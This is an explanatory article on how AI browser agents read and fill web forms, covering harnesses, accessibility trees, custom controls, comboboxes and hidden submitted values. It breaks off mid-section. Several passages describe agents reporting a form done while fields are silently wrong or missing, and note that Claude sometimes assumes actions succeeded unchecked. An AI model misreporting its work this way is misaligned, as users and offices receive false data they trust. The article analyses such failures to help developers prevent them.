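# Web agents and online forms: custom controls, hidden state and wrong submissions

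## How a browser agent reads and fills a form

A browser agent is an AI system that operates websites through the same pages people use. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as applying for a grant, and an AI model clicks, types and scrolls through the site until it judges the task done. Companies offer these agents for paperwork, among other jobs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built a browser into its desktop app, and the announcement, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, lists form filling as one use.

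Forms deserve separate treatment because an agent's mistakes on them can be sent to other people. A user can ask again if an agent misreads an article, but once it sends a wrong date to a grants office, the error is in the office's records.

Take an imaginary travel-grant application. It has a Submit button and seven controls to fill, a control being any part of a form that takes a value or triggers an action:

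1. Name: a plain text box.
2. Country: a drop-down menu of the kind every browser supplies.
3. Home city: an autocomplete, meaning a text box that suggests places as the applicant types. It stores the number of the chosen place instead of the place's name.
4. Travel dates: a calendar on which the applicant picks a first and a last day and then presses Apply.
5. Project summary: a text editor that the page loads only after a click on "Add summary".
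6. "Previously funded?": a choice of Yes or No, with No already selected.
7. Declaration: a checkbox beside a statement that the answers are true.

The applicant, Ines Duarte, lives in Porto and wants to travel from 4 to 9 May 2027. She held a grant from the same fund in 2023, so her answer to the sixth question is Yes.

### One turn of the loop

The model interacts with the page only through the harness, the software that turns a page into an observation for the model and turns the model's choices into browser actions. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a family of openly released models for operating software, describes the basic cycle as observing the software, choosing an action, executing it and using the feedback to continue.

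An observation is more than a view of the page. In the text-based harness of *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the model receives the user's instruction, its own last action with any error that action raised, the page's address, and a list of the visible controls, each with a short identifier. For the grant form, a harness built on Playwright, a browser-automation tool, would produce a list something like this one, in the notation of Playwright's *Snapshots*:

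```
- textbox "Name" [ref=e3]
- combobox "Country" [ref=e5]
- combobox "Home city" [ref=e8]
- button "Travel dates" [ref=e11]
- button "Add summary" [ref=e14]
- radio "Yes" [ref=e17]
- radio "No" [checked] [ref=e18]
- checkbox "I declare that these answers are true" [ref=e20]
- button "Submit" [ref=e22]
```

The model replies with a request to type "Ines Duarte" into e3. The harness looks up e3 in a table that links it to the actual element in the browser, types the text there and returns a fresh list, which completes one turn.

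The identifiers expire when the page changes. A number that pointed to a Cancel button in one observation can point to a Delete button in the next, as Vardanyan (2025) warns in *Building Browser Agents*, an account of a year running the form-filling product FillApp. The FillApp harness therefore attaches a version number to every identifier and refuses any action that uses an outdated identifier.

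A model can also request several actions in a single turn. Anthropic's developer guide, *Browser use tool*, instructs developers to run such a batch in order and stop at the first failure, because later actions assume that earlier ones worked. In Vardanyan's test, GPT-5.1 completed a 28-field form in 104.5 seconds with 10 tool calls when it grouped the fields, and in 245.1 seconds with 38 calls when it took them one by one. But the model does not look at the page between fields in a batch. On the grant form, a batch would suit the name and the country but not the home city, whose suggestions do not appear until someone starts typing.

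The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no further action. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide to operating a whole desktop, treats such a reply as completion and does not check the result separately. According to *Probe to Act* (2026), most earlier systems keep only a window of past actions and the reasons for them, and discard old screenshots and page trees to save tokens, the units of text and image that a model processes. Ten steps after filling in the dates, the model may therefore have only its own note that it did so. To reduce this problem, the NorthCUA harness instructs the model that summarises a long history to keep issued actions separate from observed effects, so that a record of clicking on 9 May is not mistaken for evidence that the form holds 9 May.

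### Four ways to see a page

The fullest description of a page is the DOM, the browser's internal tree of every element on it. A harness can pass this tree to the model as text, and the model then refers to an element by an identifier from the markup or one the harness has added. This text can be very long. Vardanyan found that a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines of HTML, most of them wrappers and styling. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, calculated that one 20-step task on GPT-4.1 would cost about $40 with a DOM of a million tokens.

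Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a simplified version of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It leaves out decoration and keeps each element's role, name and state. In this form the weight field shrinks to a few lines. The preprocessing in *Region4Web* (2026) follows a common pattern. The software extracts the tree from Chrome, removes elements with no accessible content, and writes each remaining one as a number, a role, a name and a value. The model identifies its target by number. The tree depends on what the site's code declares about its controls, so if a button has no label, the model doesn't get one.

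A third method uses a screenshot with numbered elements. The harness locates the clickable elements, draws a numbered box around each one on the screenshot, and gives the image to the model. The model outputs something like "click 5", and the harness maps the 5 back to an element. This works well on a sparse page, but Vardanyan reports that on a calendar with day cells 24 pixels wide, the labels overlap until the image is unreadable. The harness also cannot number anything that is missing from the DOM.

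With only a screenshot, the model gives screen coordinates, counted in pixels from the top left corner. This resembles what a person does, and it also works on content that a site draws directly onto the screen without separate elements, which the accessibility tree does not describe. But a screenshot does not show the options in a closed menu, as Lù and colleagues point out. Coordinates also identify only a position, so if a banner loads and pushes the form down, the click lands on whatever has moved into that spot. Anthropic therefore recommends element references wherever the accessibility tree is usable, and coordinates for the rest.

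Many harnesses mix these methods. NorthCUA's web agent receives a screenshot and information from the DOM, while Vardanyan's agent uses the accessibility tree and takes a screenshot when the tree is not enough. The choice of method has a large effect on some models. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *ComponentBench* that GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of short tasks on single controls with the accessibility tree and 48.9% with screenshots and coordinates alone.

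### The tools, and two kinds of control

The model can act only through the tools that the harness provides. Vardanyan lists sixteen. Nine act on the page: click, type, hover, press a key, select an option, upload a file, drag, pan and focus. The other seven wait for something to appear or vanish, answer a browser pop-up, open an address, go back, manage tabs, fetch a new accessibility snapshot and take a screenshot. There is no tool for choosing travel dates or a city, so the model has to do this through clicks and keystrokes. The number of steps depends on who built the control.

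Some controls are built into the browser, such as text boxes, menus, radio buttons and checkboxes. The site's author writes a line or two of HTML, and the browser draws the control, responds to mouse and keyboard, keeps the current value, describes the control in the accessibility tree and includes it when the form is submitted. The name, country, "previously funded?" and declaration fields all use built-in controls. An agent can often set one in a single step. Playwright's *Interaction* gives an example in which one call with the value "United States" sets a country menu, and Anthropic's toolset has a form_input tool that sets a form element's value directly.

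A custom control is one that the site builds in JavaScript, often because the browser has no suitable one. HTML has no control for a range of dates, for example, so the grant form's calendar has to be custom, and so do its city autocomplete and its text editor. The site's own code must then do every job that the browser did for the country menu, including declaring what the control is and what state it is in through a web standard called ARIA. If the code omits the declaration, the accessibility tree contains little about the control, and Playwright's *Keyboard & Mouse* recommends falling back on screenshots and mouse coordinates. The one-step tools become unreliable too. Vardanyan notes that the select-an-option tool might not work on a custom dropdown, so the agent has to click the menu open and then click the option.

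Many custom controls come from shared libraries, so an awkward date picker in one library can trouble an agent on many unrelated sites. Guan and colleagues compiled 97 types of control from the accessibility guide of the standards body W3C and the catalogues of six libraries. They built their test pages mainly with three of those libraries, Ant Design, MUI and Mantine.

With custom controls, a choice also tends to remain a draft until a separate step, the commit, makes it take effect. One of Guan and colleagues' test pages contains three nearly identical tables. The agent must filter the Invoices table to late payments in euros and then press that table's own Apply button. If it selects both filters correctly but never presses Apply, it fails the test. The grant form's calendar also requires a commit, so highlighting two days does nothing until Ines, or her agent, presses Apply.

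### Three values and the Submit button

A filled control has a displayed value, which appears on screen, and a stored value, which the page's code holds. The payload is the data the browser sends to the server on submission. WHATWG's *Form control infrastructure*, part of the standard that defines HTML, describes a control's value as "its internal state" and notes that it might not match what the user has entered. For example, if someone types "three" into a box that expects digits, the value does not change. Custom controls add other ways for the displayed and stored values to differ.

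On the grant form the three values differ even when nothing has gone wrong. This is a correct application, with an invented place number:

| Control | Displayed value | Stored value | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Ines Duarte | Ines Duarte | name=Ines Duarte |
| Country | Portugal | PT | country=PT |
| Home city | Porto, Portugal | 7714 | city_id=7714 |
| Travel dates | 4–9 May 2027 | 2027-05-04 and 2027-05-09 | start=2027-05-04, end=2027-05-09 |
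| Project summary | A formatted paragraph | The same text with its formatting codes | summary=(text and codes) |
| Previously funded? | Yes selected | yes | funded=yes |
| Declaration | A ticked box | checked | declaration=agreed |

When Submit is pressed on a simple form, the browser first checks the limits that the page declares, such as required fields and minimum lengths. It then pairs the name of each qualifying control in the code with its current value. W3C calls these "successful controls". According to the tutorial *Forms and debugging*, unticked checkboxes, disabled controls and controls without a name do not qualify. A companion page, *Which controls are submitted*, has a form with three text boxes, a newsletter checkbox and a Save button. One text box has no name, another is disabled and the checkbox is unticked, so the browser sends only `displayName=Ada&action=save`.

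Finally, the browser sends the pairs to the address the form specifies, either in the URL or in the body of the request. Many sites replace this sequence with JavaScript that gathers the stored values and sends them in the site's own format. In both cases the server receives only the payload. The payload above does not contain the words "Porto, Portugal", so if the place number is missing, the grants office has no home city for Ines, whatever the page displayed.

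The agent cannot withdraw the request after sending it. Klepper and Kulikowski (2025), in *Introduction to agents*, a Google guide for web developers, advise that agents ask the user before submitting a form with sensitive information. Checking the payload beforehand is harder, because neither Vardanyan's sixteen tools nor the default set in Anthropic's browser toolset includes one that reads it. A model could inspect stored values with Anthropic's tool for running JavaScript in the page, but Anthropic leaves that tool off by default because it widens what a manipulated page could make Claude do.

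### Right, blank, visibly failed, silently wrong

When the agent stops, each field is in one of four states. It is right if the payload contains the answer Ines would have given. It is blank if the agent left it empty and told her so. It has visibly failed if there was a sign of trouble, such as an error from the harness, red text on the site rejecting the dates, or a report from the agent that it could not operate the calendar. It is silently wrong if the value is wrong or missing, no error appeared, and the agent reported success.

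An agent can submit the wrong answer to "Previously funded?" without misclicking. If No is already selected, the agent may leave the question alone, and the payload then contains `funded=no`. The site accepts this because No is a permitted answer.

Developers of these systems know that an agent's claim of success is weak evidence. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking the results. *WebPageBench* (2026), a test suite that records what an agent's actions changed on the site, shows the agent's claim to have finished alongside the conditions that no recorded event satisfied. OpenAI tells developers to check the saved result before reporting success, and its sample program does so. After a model fills in a visitor badge for someone named Mira, the program checks the page for the text "Badge ready: Mira" and raises an error if it is missing, whatever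 the model has answered.

The silent error does the most harm of the four outcomes because Ines has no reason to look for it. She can fill in a blank, and she can try again after a failure or phone the office. But a false "No" reaches the office along with her ticked declaration that the answers are true.

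## Controls that are unlabelled, hidden or loaded late

An agent can leave a false "No" on the grant form even when its list of controls describes that field correctly. Other mistakes begin earlier, when a control is missing from the list or is listed under the wrong name. An agent that does not know a field exists will neither fill it nor report it as blank.

### Missing and misleading labels

A person can see that the word "Name" belongs to the empty box next to it, but the browser needs that connection in the code, usually a `<label>` element that refers to the box. With that link, the accessibility tree contains `textbox "Name"`. If the developer typed "Name" as ordinary text beside the box, the tree contains an unnamed text box and the word "Name" somewhere near it. The model can usually guess the match when this happens once. If "Name" and "Emergency contact" both lack the link, the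 model must use their order to match them to two unnamed boxes.

When a text box has no label, the browser can name it after its placeholder, the grey hint that disappears once someone types. A box with the hint "e.g. Ana Silva" then appears in the agent's list as `textbox "e.g. Ana Silva"`, and the model could mistake the hint for a value already entered.

Unlabelled controls are common. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025), part of a yearly report on how people build websites, draws on a monthly crawl of 17 million sites. On mobile pages, about 35% of inputs took their accessible name from a label and 25% from a placeholder, while another 25% had no name. About one button in ten also had no name.

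The accessibility organisation WebAIM scans the home pages of the million most popular sites each year. In its latest scan, from February 2026, 51% of home pages had unlabelled inputs, and a third of all inputs lacked a proper label (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026, *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*). A year earlier, the figures were 48.2% and 34.2% (WebAIM, 2025). Between the two scans, the average number of inputs per page rose from 6.3 to 6.9, while the share without a proper label barely changed.

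The surveys use different tools on different pages, and WebAIM does not count a placeholder as a label. Together, they suggest that a third to a half of inputs lack a proper label. Neither survey focuses on application forms, and many inputs on home pages are probably search boxes and newsletter sign-ups. A grants office may also do better than the average site, since government home pages averaged 37.2 detected errors in WebAIM's 2025 scan, compared with 51 for the whole sample.

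A scan can detect a missing label much more easily than a wrong one. Suppose the developer of the grant form copied the home-city field from a payment page and forgot to change its `aria-label`, an ARIA attribute that overrides the visible label. The screen displays "Home city", but the accessibility tree contains `combobox "Billing city"`. An agent that works only from the tree might leave the field blank or enter the city from the applicant's bank details. HTTP Archive warns about this kind of mismatch on buttons, more than a quarter of which now take their names from `aria-label`. If the harness also supplies a screenshot, the model might notice the difference.

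### Elements that only act as buttons

A developer can make any element clickable by attaching a script to it. A `<div>`, HTML's generic box, can look like a button and respond to the mouse, but the accessibility tree will not list it as a button. In *Build agent-friendly websites*, a Google guide, Kulikowski and More point out that neither the DOM nor a screenshot is then enough, because the DOM contains only a `<div>` and the screenshot shows where the button is but not what it does. They advise developers to use a real `<button>`, or at least to add `role="button"` to the `<div>`. If the grant form's "Add summary" button lacked both, the agent's list might contain only the words "Add summary", which could as easily be a heading.

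In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied an Austrian news site and asked agents to carry out tasks such as taking out a subscription. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much older than today's models, inside Browser Use, an open-source harness that works mainly from the DOM. Banners at the side of the page led to the subscription page, but they were images inside links, with no button in the code. In ten runs per model, every agent used the "Subscribe" button in the header, and none clicked a banner. When the researchers laid a real button over each banner, the agents did click one, always the left one. The agents had an easier route to the same page, so the test shows that they strongly preferred real buttons but doesn't establish that they couldn't use the banners.

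Developers also use the attribute `aria-hidden="true"` to remove an element and everything inside it from the accessibility tree, which lets screen readers skip decoration. HTTP Archive found the attribute on about 66% of sites. If a developer puts it on a container that holds a working control, the control is still visible on the screen but missing from the tree.

Kulikowski and More warn that a harness that analyses the page visually might discard a control that is beneath a transparent overlay or covers 8 square pixels or less. Many sites shrink the browser's own checkbox to almost nothing and draw a more attractive one in its place. If the grant form's declaration worked this way, a size filter could remove the real checkbox and leave the agent with only the drawn one.

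### Frames, shadow DOM and canvas

Some controls have correct labels but are in a part of the page that the harness does not search, such as an embedded frame. A frame is a separate page that the browser displays inside a rectangle of the first page. Sites use frames for card-payment fields and for forms that another company hosts, and some text editors put their writing area in one. Each frame has its own DOM, so the harness must collect the contents of every frame and join them to the rest. For security, the browser prevents a script in the outer page from reading a frame from another site, so a harness that relies on such a script gives the model an empty rectangle where a person sees a working form. Harnesses that control the browser from outside can reach the frame if their developers have added support for it.

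Shadow DOM is a sealed-off part of a page where a component keeps its internal elements so that the rest of the page's code and styling do not interfere with them. An ordinary search through the page's elements stops at the boundary, but the accessibility tree includes the elements inside because the browser builds it from the page as displayed. An agent with raw DOM text can therefore miss a date picker that an agent with the accessibility tree finds. A `<label>` outside the boundary normally cannot refer to a box inside it, so the component has to supply the box's name. If the developer forgot to do this, the box has no name.

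A canvas is a single element on which the site's code draws pixels, for example to show a seating plan or a signature box. Unless the developer added a text equivalent, the agent can only click by coordinates and check the result in another screenshot.

### Long lists

To stay fast, many sites use lazy rendering, creating parts of a page only when someone scrolls to them, clicks on them or otherwise needs them. Suppose the grant form asked Ines to choose her university from a list of 900. The page might hold only the 15 rows on screen and a few on either side. An agent that searches the tree for the University of Porto would find nothing, although the entry is a few hundred rows further down. It may then report that the university is not on the list, or choose "Other". Some lists also reuse old row elements for the rows that scrolling brings in, so the same identifier can come to refer to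 a different university without causing an error.

Long texts can behave the same way. CodeMirror is a widely used code editor that sites embed in their pages. Its *System Guide* explains that the editor draws only the visible part of a large document, plus a margin. In a thread on the project's forum, *Is it possible to reliably get the full context of codemirror editor*, a developer asked why a test that read the text back from the page received only part of it, and suspected this feature. In another thread, *Viewport issues with CM 6*, a maintainer said that nobody can switch the feature off and acknowledged that it breaks the browser's own page search.

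If an agent enters a long text, reads the page back and finds half the lines missing, those lines may still be in the editor. If it concludes that its typing failed and enters the text again, the application will contain it twice.

### The project summary, step by step

The project summary brings several of these problems together. At first the page contains only the button "Add summary", which the agent's list numbers e14. A click on it sets off the following steps:

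1. The page starts to download the code of the text editor. In the meantime it removes the button and displays a grey box as a placeholder.
2. The agent's next list contains the grey box, as e29.
3. The code arrives. The page removes the grey box and puts the editor in its place, usually a `<div>` in which the browser allows typing.
4. A fresh list contains the editor under a new number. If the developer gave it no label, the line is simply `textbox [ref=e31]`.

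An agent that waits for the fourth step and types into e31 will probably succeed. If it chose e29 in the second step and acts after the third, its reference is stale because the element is no longer on the page. A strict harness raises an error, but a looser one may send the keystrokes anyway, and if no element has keyboard focus, the text isn't entered.

A page can replace a control without any visible change. Mergify, a company that sells tools to software teams, describes a test that clicks a button on a checkout form. After the test finds the button but before it clicks, React, a popular library for building web pages, redraws the form and replaces the button with an identical one. The test still refers to the old button. In Mergify's example, about 5% of runs fail this way, and screenshots from the failed runs show the button where it should be.

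An error like this at least shows the agent that something went wrong. Text can also disappear after the agent has seen it on the screen. Many sites first send a page that looks finished, then attach its scripts a little later in a process called hydration. According to Playwright's documentation, clicking an enabled button during this gap has no effect, and any text already entered is reset when the page's later code runs. An agent that typed the summary during the gap could see its text appear, mark the field as done and move on before the page erased it.

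Agents are less likely than test scripts to act before a page finishes loading, because a model usually takes longer to choose an action than the page takes to load. The risk is higher on slow connections, and when an agent runs actions in a batch, because the model doesn't pause before each one.

### Why editors keep their own copy of the text

A tool can set the text in an ordinary text box directly, but editors for formatted text or code work differently. ProseMirror, a toolkit for building editors, keeps the document in its own data structure and displays it on the page. The document can contain only the kinds of element the developer has allowed. When someone types a letter, the browser adds it to the page, and ProseMirror detects the change and applies it to its own copy. If the site's code cancels the change, ProseMirror also undoes it on the page.

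CodeMirror follows the same principle. Its guide warns developers that the editor will probably revert, right away, any changes they make to the page structure it manages. It does interpret changes inside the editable text as edits to the document. A value that a tool writes straight into the page may therefore enter the document or vanish, depending on where the tool writes it and whether the editor accepts the change.

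Setting a rich-text editor's whole text at once can give erratic results. In *Need advice on how to e2e test*, a thread on ProseMirror's forum, a developer reports that Playwright's fill command, which works this way, succeeded the first time in Chrome, but a second fill cleared the editor. Real keystrokes are better in principle, because these editors are built to handle them. The same developer also had trouble in Chrome with Playwright's key-by-key method, so an agent should still check the result.

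The most deceptive arrangement involves a second, invisible text box. CodeMirror's *Migration Guide* gives developers a short piece of code that puts the editor on the page, hides the form's original text box and adds one instruction for the moment of submission:

```
textarea.value = view.state.doc.toString()
```

This code copies the editor's text into the hidden box, and the browser sends whatever the box then contains. Suppose the grant form uses it, and an agent finds the hidden box in the DOM and writes Ines's summary into it. The agent can read the summary back from the box, but the editor is still empty, so pressing Submit replaces the summary with nothing and the payload contains `summary=`. If the site does not require a summary, no error appears. The accessibility tree omits the hidden box, so this mistake is mainly a risk for agents that work from the DOM or run JavaScript in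 the page.

A method that works for one version of an editor can also fail on the next. In *Selenium send_keys to code cell fails with JupyterLab 4*, a developer reports that after an upgrade, test scripts for JupyterLab, a browser-based programming tool, could no longer find the `textarea` element they used to type into. A reply explains that JupyterLab had moved to CodeMirror 6, an editor that has no `textarea` and takes text in an editable container instead.

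### Fields that appear after an answer

Some fields are created only after a certain answer to an earlier question. Suppose the fund changed its form so that answering Yes to "Previously funded?" added a box, "Year of last grant". When the page loads, No is selected and the box is not in the list of controls. An agent that plans from this first list fills seven controls, changing No to Yes along the way, and presses Submit without filling in the new box.

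If the new box is required, the site rejects the form, and the agent can add 2023 and try again. If it is optional, the agent submits the application without the year and reports that it filled in every field, because the new box was not on its list.

Batches make this more likely. If the agent selects Yes and presses Submit in the same batch, the model never receives a list that contains the new box. Anthropic's advice to stop a batch at the first failure does not help, because no action in the batch fails. Even when the model gets a new list, the box may be missing, because some harnesses list only visible controls. A box that opens below the edge of the screen then stays off the list until the agent scrolls.

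A field can also stay in the form after the answer that made it appear has changed. Another applicant's agent might select Yes by mistake, enter a year and then correct the answer to No. If the site's code only hides the box, the browser still sends the year, and the grants office receives an application with both a No and a year.

### Which waits help

The simplest way for software testers to handle a late-loading page is to pause for a fixed time, such as three seconds, but that is too short on a slow connection and longer than necessary on a fast one. Grafana's *waitForTimeout(timeout)*, a documentation page for the company's browser-testing tool, calls tests that wait this way "inherently flaky" and restricts such pauses to debugging. Grafana recommends waiting for a specific element instead, and says that waiting for the page to finish loading is not sufficient because many pages add,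 remove or update elements afterwards.

For the project summary, the condition could be that an editable text box has replaced the button. The harness checks repeatedly and continues as soon as the condition holds. Hyperping, a company that monitors websites, advises testers to search for the element again at every check instead of reusing one they found earlier. A new search finds the replacement when the page has redrawn the form, but it depends on a good description. If the form has two text boxes without names, a search for "the text box" can return the wrong one. FillApp's rule of refusing outdated identifiers is safer here, but it takes an extra turn.

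During hydration, a button can be visible and enabled but still do nothing, so a wait for "visible and enabled" ends too early. Playwright recommends that sites keep controls disabled until hydration finishes. *Wait for Hydration in Automated SvelteKit Browser Tests*, from the software consultancy Atomic Object, describes another remedy. Its test waits up to five seconds for a "started" marker, which appears on the page only after hydration, and then begins to type. Both remedies require the site's operator to cooperate, which an agent on a grants office's website cannot assume. The agent can still type the text, then observe the page again a little later to check that the text is still there.

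Waiting until the network has had no connections, usually for half a second, doesn't seem to require knowing what the page will display. But Hyperping notes that pages which regularly poll a server or load analytics may never meet this condition, so the wait runs until it times out.

Fields that appear only after a particular answer are harder still. A test script can wait for "Year of last grant" by name because its author knows the field will appear after Yes. An agent new to the form cannot predict which field will appear, or whether one will. It has to request a new list of fields after each answer that might change the form, compare it with the previous list, and scroll through the whole form again before pressing Submit.

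## Dropdowns, comboboxes and autocompletes

The grant form's home-city field also changes during use, showing suggestions only after the applicant starts typing. An agent can type the right city and still leave the field unset, because it must also choose the city from the suggestions.

Web developers call this kind of control a combobox. W3C's *Combobox Pattern*, a guide to building one, defines it as an input with a pop-up from which the user can choose a value. The pop-up is often a list but can also be a grid, a tree of categories or a dialog such as a calendar. An editable combobox accepts typing, while a select-only combobox, such as the grant form's country menu, takes its value only from the pop-up.

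Some browsers report an ordinary drop-down menu to screen readers as a combobox too. The agent's list of controls therefore contains both `combobox "Country"`, a menu supplied by the browser, and `combobox "Home city"`, a field built by the site's developer. The two need different actions, but their shared role does not show which is which. Custom comboboxes also differ from one another. UI-CUBE, a benchmark for agents that operate software, includes 20 kinds of combobox.

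### From opening to closing

Suppose the home-city field follows the W3C pattern and opens its list after three letters. Someone clicks the box, types "Porto", presses the Down Arrow key twice and presses Enter. The accessibility tree and a screenshot then contain the following, in the same notation as the earlier list of controls:

| Step | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything happens | `combobox "Home city"` | An empty box |
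| Focus: click the box | `combobox "Home city" [active]` | The box with a text cursor in it |
| Opening and filtering: type "Porto" | `combobox "Home city" [expanded] [active]: Porto`, and a `listbox` with three options | "Porto" in the box and three places below it |
| Highlighting: press Down Arrow twice | The same, with `[selected]` on the second option | The second place in a different shade |
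| Choosing and closing: press Enter | `combobox "Home city" [active]: Porto, Portugal`, and no `listbox` | "Porto, Portugal" in the box and no list |

The site's code must set the ARIA attribute `aria-expanded` when the list opens and `aria-selected` on the highlighted option. Keyboard focus stays on the text box, and `aria-activedescendant` points to the highlighted option. If the developer forgot `aria-selected`, an agent that reads only the accessibility tree may not know which option Enter would choose, although a screenshot would show it shaded.

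An agent can misread the word "selected" here. In the fourth row of the table, the second option is marked `[selected]`, but the field does not hold that option until the agent presses Enter. Pressing Escape closes the list without accepting the option and, on some sites, also clears the field.

The box can also be empty after a successful selection. W3C gives the example of a messaging application in which Enter adds the chosen person to the recipients and clears the box for the next name. An agent that interprets the empty box as a failure might add the same person again.

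### Getting the right list to appear

The options in a custom list are usually missing from both the tree and the screenshot until the list opens. If the grant form's country menu were custom, the agent could not know in advance whether to look for "Netherlands" or "The Netherlands". It would have to open the list and read it before choosing, which takes at least two turns.

Sites also differ in what opens the list. W3C describes lists that open when the box receives focus, when the user presses Down Arrow or a separate Open button, or when the user has typed enough matching characters. An agent that clicks the home-city box and sees no list might decide that the control is broken, when the list only opens after three letters are typed. On a select-only menu, a second click can close the list that the first one opened. *Select-Only Combobox Example*, a working sample of the pattern, behaves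 this way and keeps the old value.

The options may also arrive late. A page is unlikely to hold every town in the world, so it sends the typed letters to a server and displays the reply. Many sites send nothing until the typing pauses. Until the reply arrives, the list might be missing or might still show the results for "Por", including Portland. Skyvern, a company that sells browser agents, offers an autocomplete function that types the text and waits 1.5 seconds for the list by default. If the server takes two seconds, an agent using the default could conclude that Porto is not available. It would be better to wait until an option containing "Porto" appears, up to a limit of several seconds.

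Anthropic notes that Claude typically ends a batch of actions with a screenshot, but a screenshot taken immediately after typing may show the box before the suggestions have arrived. Pressing Enter too early is riskier. The typing tool in Playwright's *Forms* can press Enter as soon as it has entered the text, and if no option is highlighted by then, this may submit the whole application on an ordinary form.

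Typing more text can leave an autocomplete with no suggestions. A list that offers five after two letters can close after the third if nothing matches. If the grants office's server compares the text only with town names, typing "Porto, Portugal" returns no results, even though "Porto" returns the city.

The list may also fail to open because of the way the harness enters text. The fill function described in Playwright's *Actions* enters the whole text at once and triggers a single input event, which signals that the text has changed. Fields that update their suggestions on this event work normally, but a field that responds to individual key presses may do nothing, even though "Porto" is visible in the box. For such fields, Playwright has a slower function that produces every key event, and its agent tool can do the same with its `slowly` setting.

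Playwright recommends the fast method in most cases. An agent can therefore start with it and switch to single keystrokes if no list appears. It should empty the box before switching, since the keystrokes may otherwise add a second "Porto" to the first.

### Losing the choice

Once the list is open, clicking anywhere else usually closes it. What the field then holds depends on the design:

- On the select-only menu in *Select-Only Combobox Example*, the highlighted option becomes the value. Someone who used the arrow keys merely to read the options has changed the answer.
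- On an editable field with what W3C calls manual selection, the typed text becomes the value.
- On an editable field with automatic selection, the first suggestion is highlighted from the start, and it becomes the value when the user leaves the field.

With automatic selection, an agent can type the right text and still leave the field with a value it didn't choose. People run into a related problem. A user of MongoDB's database program Compass complained in the company's bug tracker that when they typed a complete query and pressed Enter, Compass replaced it with the top suggestion and ran that instead.

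The accessibility tree does not show this to the agent. The `aria-autocomplete` attribute describes the suggestions, but in the W3C pattern its value is `list` whether selection is manual or automatic. No attribute in the pattern indicates whether the field accepts text that is not on the list.

An open list can also cover the next control. Suppose a coordinate-based agent plans from one screenshot to click the home-city box, type "Porto" and click "Travel dates". If the list of places has opened over the "Travel dates" button by the third action, the click selects whichever place is at that position. Clicking by element reference is safer here because Playwright waits until nothing covers the target. If the list stays open, the click fails with an error that the agent can see.

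An agent can click an item in a pop-up list and leave the field empty because the item is only a heading. In a list of cities grouped by country, for example, "Portugal" may be a heading. W3C allows such headings to receive the highlight even though they are not valid choices.

### Any text, or only listed values

A field can treat its suggestions as optional. A search box, for example, suggests earlier searches but accepts a new one. Other fields accept only values on the list, as the home-city field does, because the grants office stores the number of a place behind the name. The same mistake has different results in the two designs:

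| What the agent does | Field that accepts any text | Field that accepts only listed values |
|---|---|---|
| Types a misspelt name | Silent error | An error message, or a blank |
| Types a correct name but chooses no option | Usually right | An error message if the field is required, otherwise often a silent blank |
| Chooses the wrong option | Silent error | Silent error |

A field that accepts only listed options is therefore safer against misspellings, if the site checks the entry. Some sites clear unlisted text when the user leaves the box, so the agent can see the problem in its next observation. Others leave the text on the screen but store nothing, and if the field is optional, the site may accept the form without showing an error.

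In *Selection issue with Combobox*, on the Ui.Vision forum, a user of an automation program describes a strict field that does produce an error. The user's script enters a name and password, then chooses a shop, "0608 Albi Lescure", with the Down Arrow key. The program does not always register the choice correctly, and when the script presses "Login", the site returns an error. The failure is visible because the site cannot log anyone in without a shop, whereas the grant form could still accept an application with no home city.

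Such checks don't help when the agent chooses the wrong option from the list. If the list contains three places called Porto, the site's code treats all three as valid.

### Menus that the browser supplies

The country menu should be the easy case. For an agent that works from screenshots, however, it can be harder than the city field.

On some platforms, the operating system draws the open dropdown menu instead of the browser, so the screenshot that the harness sends to the model does not include it. Google lists this as a known problem in the instructions for its sample browser agent. A model that clicks "Country" sees no menu in the next screenshot and may click again.

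Browser makers' documents explain why. In Mozilla's *marionette.screenshot can't get hold of popups*, a page in Firefox's bug tracker, a developer writes that pop-ups are separate operating-system windows and that a drawing of the browser window cannot include them. Chromium's *Intent to ship*, an announcement from the project behind Chrome, says the ordinary menu can extend beyond the page area.

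Firefox has at times kept its menus within the page area so that a malicious site could not use one to cover the browser's own buttons, according to a comment in Mozilla's tracker. But a menu can appear over the page without being part of it. According to another comment in the tracker, the page sent its options to the browser's main process, which created the menu.

The problem persists in newer browsers. In *Enable native menus for content select on macOS*, the Firefox developer sam describes a change that makes Firefox on Macs show these menus as operating-system menus from version 151, released in 2026. Firefox's automated tests had to change because some of them simulated clicks on the old kind of menu.

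Since Chrome 135, a site can opt into a dropdown menu that its developers can restyle. Chrome for Developers' *The &lt;select&gt; element can now be customized with CSS* (2025) says this menu no longer extends outside the browser pane. This should make it easier to capture in a screenshot, but only on sites that have opted in.

As a workaround, Google suggests either running the agent in a browser hosted by Browserbase or adding a script that replaces each of the browser's menus with a custom one, though it warns that the script does not always work. Browserbase had a similar problem until April 2025. Its *Native select support is out!* (2025) reports that clicking one of these menus in the live view had shown no options, so users could change it only with the keyboard.

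An agent that cannot see the open menu can fall back on the keyboard. When a country menu is in focus, typing "Portugal" normally moves to that entry. Typing only "Po" could stop at Poland, so the agent should type the whole name and check what the closed menu displays.

Agents that use the accessibility tree, by contrast, can see options that they cannot click. The tree may list every country while the menu is closed, each with its own identifier, so a model naturally tries to click "Portugal". The programmer cooleryu, in *fix(input): stop native select option clicks from timing out*, traces the resulting error in a set of agent tools from the Chrome DevTools project. The option has no position on the page while the menu is closed, so the click waits for one until it times out.

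cooleryu proposed in April 2026 that a click on such an option should set the menu directly. A maintainer agreed with the general approach but replied that models usually pick the right tool, called fill, without help. This failure is therefore probably uncommon, and it does produce an error.

### How tools choose between methods

The simplest way to handle a browser-supplied menu is to set its value without opening it. Playwright's form tool fills several controls in one call, and the model gives the type and value of each. For a combobox, the value is the option's text, such as "Portugal" for the country menu. The tool works even if screenshots can't show the menu.

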